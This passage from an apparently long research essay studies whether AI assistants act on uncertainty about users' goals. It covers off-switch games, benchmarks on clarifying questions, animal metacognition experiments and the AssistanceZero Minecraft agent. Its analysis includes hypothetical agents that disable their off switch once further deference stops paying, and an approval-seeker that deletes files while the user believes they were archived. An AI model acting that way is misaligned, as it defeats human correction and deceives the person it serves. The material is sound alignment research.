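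A single unobserved session could give a misleading result, because that threshold depends on how much the agent values approval. If the approval-seeker valued approval at 100, it would ask whenever v exceeded one thirtieth. A better test is to lower the chance of discovery in steps and see whether the questions stop. Even then, a capable agent may correctly suspect that the experimenters will read the logs.

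The clearest test is a case where winning the person's approval conflicts with achieving their goal. Suppose a software fault causes archived batches to be reported as deleted and vice versa. The assistant knows about the fault, but the person doesn't and will never check. After one "keep" tag, the helper archives the batch. The approval-seeker deletes it, because a person who wants the files archived will be pleased to read that they were. At 0.7 both assistants ask, and if the person answers "archive", the helper archives the batch and the approval-seeker deletes it.

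| Situation | Probability of "archive" | Helper | Approval-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person checks the result | 0.7 | Asks | Asks |
| The person's thanks don't depend on the result | 0.7 | Asks | Doesn't ask, and is indifferent between the actions |
| The person never learns the result | 0.7 | Asks | Doesn't ask, and is indifferent between the actions |
| The reports are swapped | 0.955 | Archives | Deletes |

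The swapped reports are more informative than the two cases in which the approval-seeker is indifferent. An indifferent agent might keep asking and archiving out of habit, since training usually rewarded both. When the reports are swapped, following that habit reduces the approval it gets.

Passing these tests would be evidence that an assistant is not seeking the person's actual approval, but it could still be seeking a kind of approval that depends on the goal itself. For example, an assistant that aims at what the person would approve of if they knew everything would archive the batch despite the swapped reports. Its ranking of outcomes depends on what the person wants, so it counts as a helper here.

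### Whether the helper's objective is fixed as well

The helper might seem to have a fixed objective too, which is to maximise the reward that this person's goal defines. On this reading, it is certain of that objective and uncertain only about a fact, which is what the person wants. Stuart Russell, who co-authored the first papers on assistance games, gives this reading some support. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he begins the first of his three principles for AI with the words "The machine's only objective". In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the principles, the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, the robot is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

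The mathematics also supports the objection, because in the hidden-variable form of an assistance game the goal is an unseen fact like any other. If θ counts as part of the outcome, u(o, θ) is a single fixed function, just as v(o) is. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* observes that learning people's true utility function only adds to an agent's knowledge of the world, and that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn it for instrumental reasons.

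The objection is correct, but the helper and the approval-seeker still do opposite things when the reports are swapped, however one describes their objectives. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares the helper's position to being told to maximise whatever is written on a sheet of paper in someone else's safe deposit box. The instruction is definite, but a person who received it might not know whether to make paperclips or staples. "Objective uncertainty" can still describe this condition, in which the agent's ranking of possible outcomes depends on something it doesn't know.

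The fixed overall aim gives the agent a reason to learn. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes two ways to model an agent that updates its values. The agent may have a probability distribution over values that it revises as it gets new information, or there may be a series of agents, each using new information to determine its successor's values.

An agent whose objective itself changed with each answer would have a motive to prevent the answers. Suppose the file assistant is a series of such agents, and today's agent judges everything by the current average, which puts archiving at 7 and deleting at 3. If it asks a question, its successor will archive the batch with probability 0.7 and delete it with probability 0.3. Today's agent values that prospect at 5.8, or 4.8 after the penalty for asking. Archiving at once is worth 7, so today's agent avoids the question. The helper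 values the same question at 9, because it treats the answer as information about a goal that was there all along.

It also matters that the person's goal doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that scores outcomes by one utility function until someone presses a button and by another afterwards. The AI gains by causing the press if the second function is easier to satisfy, and by preventing it if the first is easier. A file assistant could have a similar incentive. Suppose some files are locked, so the assistant can earn 10 by archiving for someone who wants files archived, but only 6 by deleting for someone who wants them deleted. If its objective were whatever the person finally said, it would gain 4 by persuading someone who wants files deleted to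 say "archive" instead. It would gain nothing by doing this if its objective were the person's actual goal and that goal stayed fixed.

Real goals are less fixed than that. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, acknowledges that people's preferences change with experience, and that a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He also says his proposal differs from ordinary AI because information about preferences flows while the machine is running. He notes that the agent can average over the possible objectives without loss only if it can't get more evidence about them.

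### Fully updated deference

That condition limits how long uncertainty can make an agent defer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite rational agents' default incentives to resist shutdown. The off-switch calculation seemed to show that uncertainty about the objective would produce such cooperation. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that the cooperation would end once the agent had learned all it could about the objective. They called this the problem of fully updated deference.

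*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the argument with an AI that thinks it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI takes this as strong evidence against blue paperclips, which leaves the other two options. Suppose that making the right item is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Making either remaining item, or half of each, has an expected value of 0.5. If people working without the AI would achieve 0.6, the AI does better to let them switch it off.

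But the AI can also refuse to be switched off, find out which item people want, and then make it. This is worth 1 minus any value lost in finding out, so it beats deferring whenever that loss is less than 0.4. What the people know is valuable to the AI, but it can learn this without letting them decide.

This can affect the AI's behaviour before it has learned anything. In an exchange with Russell printed in the same post, Yudkowsky says that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, even if it is far from certain. From then on, it behaves like an agent that is certain of the average reward. It can foresee reaching that point, so it will defend itself now so that it can act then.

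*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* accordingly suggests that people who expect uncertainty to make an agent cautious should think about how much the agent expects to learn. If bₜ is the agent's distribution over utility functions now and bₜ₊ₘ its distribution m steps later, the proposed measure is

E[KL(bₜ₊ₘ ‖ bₜ)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. An agent could remain very uncertain and still have an expected gain of zero.

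This improves on measuring uncertainty alone, but like entropy, it leaves out the payoffs. The agent has a reason to defer because what the person can still add is valuable, and that value may fall to zero while the agent still has plenty to learn.

#### When the agent has learned the wrong goal

A system that stops deferring to a person need not harm them. If the file assistant has correctly learned that the person wants the batch archived, and they hit "stop" by accident, carrying on serves them better. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* accepts this and calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible". The commenter is more worried about two things the system would need first: a prior that is sure to include the true utility function, and a correct rule for interpreting behaviour as evidence. The designers have to choose that rule because no observation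 can supply it.

The file example shows what happens without them. Suppose the person wants the files left where they are, but the assistant's prior allows only "archive" and "delete". The person tags ten files "keep", meaning that nobody should move them, and the odds in favour of archiving rise to about 8 billion to 1. When the assistant begins to archive the batch, the person protests. If the assistant treats the protests as independent, and each as 19 times as likely from someone who wants deletion, it will switch to deleting the files after eight protests. It will never settle on leaving them in place, because that goal has a prior probability of zero, which no number of protests can raise.

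Russell objects that this sort of case depends on a bad prior. An assistance-game agent should begin with a weak prior and converge gradually. While it can still learn, it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and observe more. It would become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He adds that if the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that secures 99.9 per cent of its value, people would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

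Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write down a prior that good. He worries that, under any rule people now know how to state, the agent would stop looking for evidence while its average was still far from what people value. He argues that a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to stop, but would not make it any more willing to be stopped. The agent is uncertain about which of the goals its rule allows is correct, but not about the rule itself, so if the designers had left out one line of the rule, the AI would not let them add it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the same failure as an AI that works out where its learning will end and then ignores people who say that the learning process itself went wrong.

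Russell also replies that refusing to be switched off in order to keep observing is itself a plan, so the off-switch result applies to it. Unless the plan is certain to be harmless, the agent should announce it and let the person decide. He is right under the original game's assumptions that the person knows the goal and never errs.

The paperclip example assumes, however, that observing first is better than shutdown under every theory the AI considers. If observing reduces the value by 0.1, it is still worth 0.9 whichever item people want, while shutdown is worth 0.6. No theory the AI considers makes pressing the switch correct, so it has to treat a press as a mistake, and it does better to disable the switch if it thinks there is any chance that someone will press it. This is the right conclusion if the AI's theories include the truth and its estimates are accurate. Otherwise, the AI needs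 the evidence that a press provides but has no way to learn from it.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the main question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. That seems right, and the off-switch theorem can't answer this question because it takes the agent's model as given. Russell's reply is strongest for agents with limited tasks, where designers can list the plausible goals and leave some probability for "none of these". It is weaker for an agent that has to infer everything people value from their behaviour.

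Some later proposals avoid the difficulty by not relying on uncertainty for deference. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides an agent's utility into five parts with a strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, task reward. Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. An agent of this kind would leave its switch alone even if it were certain of the person's goal and expected to lose task reward by being stopped. A helper that defers because of uncertainty would leave the switch alone only while it could still learn something from the person's decision worth more than that loss.

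## Behaviour that would reveal objective uncertainty, and its rival explanations

An agent might leave its off switch alone, or ask a well-chosen question, because it is uncertain about its goal. But training may have taught it to ask whenever a request looks vague, or rewarded it simply for asking. Its designers may also have built in deference that does not depend on uncertainty. Each of these would produce some of the behaviour expected of an uncertain agent, so a researcher has to change the payoffs, the evidence or the person and see whether the agent responds as an uncertain one would. An approval-seeking assistant could pass most of these tests, so they supplement tests that distinguish such an assistant from a helper.

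### Asking when the answer is worth it

When the stakes are equal, an answer raises the file assistant's expected reward by ten times the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose the rewards for the batch are multiplied by k and each question subtracts c from the total. At a 0.7 probability of "archive", the assistant should ask when 3k is greater than c. After one "keep" tag, it should ask when about 0.45k is greater than c. If c is 1, asking should begin at k = 1/3 before any tags and at about k = 2.2 after one.

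The agent should thus ask more often as the stakes rise and less often as the penalty for asking grows. A rule that responds to wording could produce the same pattern, because high-stakes requests tend to mention lawyers, patients or deadlines. A researcher can exclude such a rule by keeping the request identical and teaching the payoffs separately, as in the test of probabilistic transfer. The researcher can also double both the stakes and the penalty. An agent that weighs one against the other should behave as before, while an agent that reacts to large numbers may not.

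An agent should also stop asking when no answer would change its action. If wrongly archiving the batch earned the full 10, the assistant should archive without asking, no matter how vague the request. An agent following a rule to ask about vague requests would still ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses this kind of control, pairing scenarios where an agent should hold back with variants where it should act.

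Experiments on people provide a rough baseline. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When there were many drinks to list, people asked what the customer wanted more often if the customer's preference was uncertain. When there were few, uncertainty made no credible difference to how often they asked, and they more often listed everything.

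In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act when, for example, a friend wanted a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rating for asking rose by about 20 points once there was any uncertainty, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. More serious mistakes added about 4.5 points. The flat response to further uncertainty could come from a simple threshold, but a value-of-information calculation also predicts it when asking is only a small burden. By that calculation, for instance, the file assistant should ask at every probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Varying the burden of asking could have separated these explanations, but the experiment held it fixed.

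### How often language models ask

Many chat models have asked clarifying questions too rarely for a fine-grained test to reveal much. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) reports an average score of 24.2 per cent for asking them, and twelve older models scored below 10. The latest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception among older models at 66.9, but its score fell with almost any addition to the query, even a request to be a helpful assistant. Its questions probably depended partly on surface cues, since such an addition gives no information about the person's goal.

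Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for missing information when they can't succeed without it. The researchers removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". An agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a missing piece of information only if the agent asked about it. The percentages below are the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

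| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The answers were clearly useful, since the benchmark includes only tasks that models almost never solved without them. The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude noticed more often, but did not always act on it. In 45 per cent of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A model can therefore express doubt that has little influence on what it does.

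More reasoning does not necessarily help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort. At the higher levels, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not consistently improve.

### Varying the stakes and the cost

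*LHAW* (2026) comes closest to varying how much a question burdens the user while keeping the request the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted tasks with different notes about the user added to its instructions. One note described a user sitting with the model and waiting to answer, and another described a busy executive. The model completed more of the work with the waiting user, scoring 64.9 per cent on the tasks' checkpoints against 56 per cent with the executive. But it gained more from each question it asked the executive, which suggests that it saved those questions for where they mattered.

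An agent that weighs the burden of interrupting the user should show that pattern. However, the notes also gave the model instructions. The first included "Do not guess", and the second told it to interrupt only if it would otherwise make a factual error. A model that simply followed these instructions would produce the same result. A cleaner version would state only how much an interruption burdens the user and leave the model to work out when to ask.

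Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, varied the stakes and the penalty for asking in a game of twenty questions. Identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10, while each question deducted between 0.01 and 0.20. Their method prompts a language model for the probability of each possibility and of each answer, then calculates whether any question is worth the penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05, the method scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best of several tuned alternatives. At a penalty of 0.20 it asked too much, scoring −0.96 when asking nothing would have scored 0. Telling a model to ask if it wasn't confident gave inconsistent results.

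The stakes in this experiment changed along with the subject, so it is hard to separate their effect from the effect of medical language. The value-of-information calculation also happens outside the model. Its success is evidence that a model's stated probabilities can support sensible decisions about asking questions, but not that the model would use them without help. None of these experiments gives an unaided model the same request while varying stakes and cost separately, which would be needed to exclude a rule based on wording.

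### When training pays for questions

A model may also ask questions because training rewarded asking them. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each on-target question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward that depended on the share of gaps it had discovered. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself.

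The transfer between subjects makes a narrow rule about database wording unlikely. But consider an agent that only wants this reward. If a question is on target with probability r, the expected payment is

0.3r − 0.1(1 − r) = 0.4r − 0.1.

This is positive whenever r is above 0.25, and the final reward further increases the incentive to ask. Neither reward depends on the stakes or on whether the finished work succeeds. Every gap in the benchmark prevents success, so an agent that asks to get the reward looks the same as one that asks because it needs the answer.

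Other training methods leave the same ambiguity. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 for answering too early and gives up to 1 for a question that covers all the missing points. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) gives part of its reward for questions that follow typical patterns of clarification and contain keywords for the type of ambiguity, which could directly encourage the agent to learn a rule about wording. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the information that a question yields. This is closer to the theoretical ideal, but the value of information also depends on the payoffs.

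A researcher could separate a learned liking for questions from a need for answers by giving the trained agent tasks in which a missing detail has no effect on the result. An agent that asks only when it needs the answer should go ahead without that detail. It would also be useful to test the reverse case, in which a person's reply is garbled and repeating the question is worthwhile, even though training may have penalised repetition.

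### Choosing the question and using the answer

An uncertain agent should ask about whichever differences between goals affect its choice. Suppose an assistant is 0.7 confident about what a person wants done with their files, and the stakes are equal either way. People are also evenly split between wanting blue and yellow folder icons, regardless of what they want done with the files, but the assistant can't change the icons. It should ask about the files, even though asking about the icons would remove more uncertainty.

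An agent that had learned a habit of asking the standard question about files would also give the right result here, so the control has to change which question is best. If archiving becomes safe and the assistant earns an extra 4 for choosing the right icon colour, the question about files is worth 0.3 and the question about icons is worth 2, although each removes as much uncertainty as before. An agent that asks questions to improve its decision should switch to the question about icons.

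Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared these two ways of choosing questions. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose what the user might want, generate hypothetical answers to possible questions, and estimate how much each would improve the result. With GPT-5.4-mini, variants designed only to reduce uncertainty produced results of similar quality but used 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

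After a clear answer, the agent should act on it and stop asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested this with shopping conversations in which someone might refer to "that jacket" when there were several. Naming the right item added 1 to the score, naming the wrong one subtracted 1, and each question subtracted 0.1. Without extra training, the language model Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9 per cent of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9 per cent of those that did. It scored 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart, and few were attempts to clarify anything, so counting questions alone would have been misleading.

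Training changed this almost completely. A model trained to imitate an ideal questioner asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and it stopped after the right number of questions 98 per cent of the time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then froze this model and trained a small separate component to choose between its questions and its answers. More than 99 per cent of the component's decisions fitted the rule "ask while more than one candidate is left".

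This is about the best result a learned asking policy could give, but it doesn't show that the agent calculates the value of asking. With two equally likely candidates, a guess has an expected score of 0, and an answer that identifies the right one raises it to 1. That gain is ten times the penalty for asking, so an agent that weighed the two would follow the same rule. Its behaviour would differ only if the penalty were above 1, because guessing would then be better. The main experiments kept the penalty at 0.1, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that the imitating model's decisions don't change with it. The clear cases also listed just one candidate, so a model could tell from the length of the list whether to ask.

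Varying the reliability of answers provides another control. Suppose the file assistant gives archiving a probability of 0.7 when a colleague of the person, who is known to be right 60 per cent of the time, says "delete". The odds in favour of archiving become 7 × 0.4 to 3 × 0.6, a probability of 0.61. With equal stakes, asking the person is now worth 3.9, so the assistant should ask. If the person reliably answers "delete", it should delete the batch and ask nothing more. An agent that obeys the latest message would delete as soon as the colleague spoke, and one that likes asking might keep asking after the person had answered.

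### Keeping options open

An agent in doubt also has reason to prefer reversible actions. When the assistant can't ask but can put the batch on hold for a reward of 8, it should do so at 0.7 and archive the batch at 0.955. A learned aversion to destructive-sounding actions such as deleting could produce similar caution.

Changing which action is reversible would distinguish these explanations. Suppose deleted files go to a bin the person can easily restore them from, so wrongly deleting earns 9, while archived files go into permanent storage and wrongly archiving earns 0. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person wanting the batch archived, deleting has an expected reward of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 9.3, compared with 7 for archiving and 8 for holding. The assistant should therefore delete the batch, even though it thinks the person probably wants it archived. An agent that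 avoids anything called "delete" would not delete it, and an agent that acts on its best guess would archive it.

The preference for reversible actions should also weaken as the assistant becomes more certain. With the original equal stakes, an assistant that is 99.5 per cent sure should archive the batch, while one with a built-in preference for low impact might still keep it on hold.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a related prediction by letting users correct an answer after receiving it. Mistakes then matter less, and a correction provides information that the assistant would otherwise have to ask for. With Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were allowed, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for every other method they compared. REVOIR performs the calculation explicitly, so its success mainly confirms that the prediction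 is right. We learn more about what agents do without the calculation from the failure of the other methods, which included ordinary reasoning and a model fine-tuned to ask questions.

### Deference without uncertainty

An agent that defers because it is uncertain should defer less to a person who often makes mistakes. In the off-switch example, the agent stopped deferring when the person's error rate exceeded 30 per cent, and this limit fell as the agent became surer of its plan.

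Nayebi's proposal shows how an agent could defer without meeting this prediction. In the one-step version, the agent can act, wait for the person's decision or switch itself off. Its highest-priority score is +1 for waiting and −1 for either other choice. The agent maximises the sum of this score and four lower-priority scores, weighted α₁ to α₅ in order of priority.

On the highest priority, waiting beats acting by 2α₁. If the task reward lies between −B and B, then truthfulness, low impact and the task can together favour acting by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. Nayebi requires that

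α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

so these other considerations can never outweigh waiting. He proves that the best policy waits whatever the agent observes, and notes that this holds however error-prone the person is. It also avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found, in which giving the person more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less. If the person in the off-switch example always chose wrongly, deferring would be worth −3 and acting would be worth 4, but an agent of Nayebi's kind would still wait.

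Such an agent may also contain a posterior. Nayebi's scores for switch access and low impact use the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world, which might include what the person wants. A researcher could decode those beliefs, see the agent defer, and wrongly conclude that the beliefs explained the deference. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, gives an older example of deference that does not depend on doubt about goals. He adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent to counter its incentive to resist changes to its goals.

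Researchers can distinguish these designs from deference based on uncertainty by varying the person's error rate. They should convey the error rate through a record of past decisions and keep the description of the person the same, because an agent may have learned to defer to anyone who sounds competent. The limit should also fall when the agent receives better evidence about the plan. Passing this test is evidence of uncertainty but doesn't measure safety, and designers may well prefer an agent that fails it by always deferring.

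### Opt-out experiments with animals

Researchers who study animals have long faced a similar problem. They want to know whether an animal can tell how well it remembers something, a form of metacognition, but they can only observe its behaviour. In a 2001 experiment, Robert Hampton showed rhesus macaques an image and later tested whether they could pick it out from others. On some trials, the monkeys could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys' memory worsened with longer delays and that they declined tests after long delays.

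The monkeys were more often correct on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, and when they could decline, their accuracy remained high even after long delays. This is evidence against the explanation that they had learned to avoid tests after long delays because those tests had earned them few rewards. If that were the reason, they would have declined regardless of what they remembered, and their accuracy after a given delay would have been the same whether or not they had chosen the test.

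The same comparison works for the file assistant in sessions where the person has opened two files. If the assistant can't ask, its best guess is right in 93.6 per cent of these sessions. If it can ask, it should do so only when the person has tagged one file but not the other, which happens in 18 per cent of these sessions. Its guesses in the rest are then right 98.8 per cent of the time. If it asked in a random 18 per cent instead, its guesses in the rest would still be right only 93.6 per cent of the time.

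Later experiments addressed other cues. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline a test when they have seen no image to remember. A rule about delays would not predict this, but the missing image is itself a cue. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed monkeys five images in sequence and then asked which of two had come first. When the two had appeared close together, the monkeys were less accurate and more likely to avoid the test. The two images themselves do not show how far apart they had appeared. But the monkeys could see the test while choosing whether to take it, so they may have learned to avoid tests on which they hesitated. Some experimenters therefore offer the choice before showing the test.

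The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that results of this kind don't require metacognition. An animal may have a weak belief about which image is right and a desire for food, and together these may make the certain reward more attractive than the test. Both states are first-order, meaning they concern the world and not the animal's own mind. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the mechanisms as still actively disputed.

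Carruthers's explanation is compatible with objective uncertainty, because an assistant can ask the right questions without having a belief about its own beliefs. It needs degrees of belief about the person's goal that affect its choice, which is close to what he attributes to the animals. The rival explanation that still applies to assistants is a learned response to an outward cue, such as a long delay or a vague request. The animal experiments controlled for one such cue at a time, and each new design left other cues as possible explanations.

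### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

An agent could pass every test above by looking up its actions in a table. Suppose the person opens up to ten files and the researcher tries 20 sets of payoffs. There are 2,047 possible histories of tags, so a table with 40,940 entries could list the best action in every case. An agent using this table would behave exactly like one that worked out the posterior and the value of each option.

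Testing the agent on new payoffs makes a memorised table less plausible, because the agent would need the right entries for situations it had never met. But a much shorter rule may handle those situations. If the stakes are equal, asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and no more files will arrive, the assistant should ask when there are equal numbers of tagged and untagged files or one more untagged file. If the stakes triple, it should also ask when there is one more tagged file. A rule that counts files and adjusts these limits to the payoffs would match the ideal agent without computing a probability.

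Perhaps such a count, used this way, would be the agent's uncertainty. That depends on the agent's internal organisation, much as *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes metacognition as a cognitive process and not a behavioural phenomenon. One internal quantity might govern whether the agent asks, keeps the batch on hold and defers, or the agent might have a separate rule for each. Both arrangements can produce the same behaviour in any finite set of tests, but they would respond differently if a researcher changed that quantity directly and left the tags unchanged.

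## A trained assistance-game agent: AssistanceZero

A researcher could look for such a quantity in AssistanceZero, an assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to help people build houses in Minecraft. One of its outputs is a probability distribution over the person's goal. The designers trained that output directly, so the network carries information about the goal. It is much less clear whether the distribution influences the assistant's choice of actions.

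### The building task

The person can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't. Both can move, place blocks and break blocks in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The assistant can see which player last changed each location, but the two can't talk. The blueprints come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and the tests use houses that were not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

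The reward depends on how many place and break actions the house still needs. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, whichever player takes it. Suppose a location should hold either stone or nothing, and the assistant assigns stone probability p. Placing stone has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive when stone is more likely. An assistant that acted only on its best guess would therefore make the same choice. Mistakes also do little lasting harm, because breaking a wrong block earns the lost point back.

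Uncertainty has more effect on the order in which the assistant fills locations. Placing stone is worth 0.9 on average when p is 0.95 and 0.1 when p is 0.55. Since later rewards count for less, an assistant that uses its probabilities should usually start with the location it is more sure about. A best-guess assistant would have no preference between the two.

### Four outputs and a search

The network is recurrent and takes in the history of play. Its shared layers end in 64 numbers for each location, and four small output networks, called heads, read those numbers:

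- the policy head gives a probability to each action the assistant could take;
- the value head estimates the total future reward;
- the goal head gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house;
- the human-action head gives a probability to each action the person might take next.

During training, the assistant chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves. The game-playing program AlphaZero uses the same method for chess and Go, where the rules determine the result of every move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see, so the search uses the heads' predictions of the person's actions and the reward.

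At each step of a simulation, the search picks an assistant action that the policy head favours or that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It draws a human action from the human-action head's probabilities and works out the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's distribution:

R̂(h, a^H, a^R) = Σ p̂(θ | h′) R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), summed over the goals θ,

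where h is the history so far and h′ is that history with the two simulated actions added. When the search reaches a history it has not yet simulated, it runs the network there, uses the value head to estimate what would follow, and passes the result back along the branch.

The network predicts the goal again for each simulated history, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn from the person's next move, which can make waiting worthwhile. But the search runs only 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in evaluation, so the value head would have to capture most of the long-term benefit of learning.

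After each round of play, training moves the policy head towards the actions that the search favored and the value head towards the rewards that followed. It also fits the goal head to the person's true goal and the fourth head to the person's actual actions. The goal head therefore resembles a probe with one hidden layer, except that training it also changes the shared layers.

The goal head's separate probabilities for each location are an incomplete posterior because they leave out how the locations depend on each other. Suppose a shed has 100 blocks, which are either all stone or all wood with equal probability. The head should report 0.5 for each material at all 100 locations. Summing the entropy over locations would give 100 bits, although the actual uncertainty is one bit. The expected reward is still correct because it is a sum over locations. The link between the blocks would appear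 only when the person placed one and the probabilities at all the other locations changed together.

### How much it helped

Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that does not plan ahead. In this comparison, the simulated person imitated human players. Separately, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained the way developers train language models, using a simulated person who combined imitation with planning.

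| Simulated person | Assistant | Share of house built by assistant (%) | Person's place and break actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | – | 200 |
| Imitation | PPO, basic version | 0.0 | 203 |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 7.2 | 191 |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 27.0 | 158 |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero without search | 27.3 | 158 |
| Imitation and planning | None | – | 245 |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained predictor | 2.3 | 240 |
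| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned predictor | 2.9 | 241 |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 26.0 | 179 |

PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint. When it couldn't, most of its early attempts at placing blocks were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build little or nothing. An observer might mistake that for caution under uncertainty, so inaction in this task is only weak evidence of such caution.

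Laidlaw and colleagues also trained some PPO assistants to predict the goal, using a head like AssistanceZero's. The best of these built 2.8 per cent of the house, while the same design without goal prediction built 7.2 per cent. Training a network to predict the goal evidently does not always improve its policy, though these agents' predictions may have been poor.

The pretrained predictor fits the byproduct argument more closely. It learned to predict a simulated builder's next action from 10,000 sessions with the blueprints removed. Laidlaw and colleagues say its representations allow it to "understand the structure of human goals", yet it saved the person only about 5 actions out of 245. A predictor used as an assistant does what it expects the person to do next, which may not be what helps them most.

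That comparison has some weaknesses as evidence that the predictor had knowledge it didn't use. It measured building, so it can't show how accurately a probe would have recovered the goal from the predictor's activations. The fine-tuned version also had only nine sessions of an expert helper to imitate, while AssistanceZero had trained with the same simulated person that the test used.

A study with 16 real people removes the last of these concerns. Each person built a house alone, with the fine-tuned predictor, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the predictor an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

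The choice of simulated person in training probably contributed to this. Assistants trained with near-optimal simulated builders did worst when paired with other simulated people, as one would expect if their inferences about the goal relied on a poor model of human behaviour.

Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero broke the rest. It could have done this because it had a posterior over wall heights, or because it had learned to repeat the person's corrections on neighbouring blocks.

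### A belief used in training and a belief used in acting

Without search, AssistanceZero picks its actions from the policy head alone, so the goal head's output does not affect its choices. This version built 27.3 per cent of the house, which is indistinguishable from the standard version's 27.0 per cent given the margins of error. The standard version uses the goal head in its 20 simulations, but this made no measurable difference to the average share built. Using the goal head may still have changed individual choices, since two assistants can build equal amounts in different ways.

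The goal distribution had already influenced the policy head during training, when the policy head learned to match a search that averaged over possible houses. The policy head could have learned those choices without representing the distribution, just as the file assistant could follow a table of correct actions.

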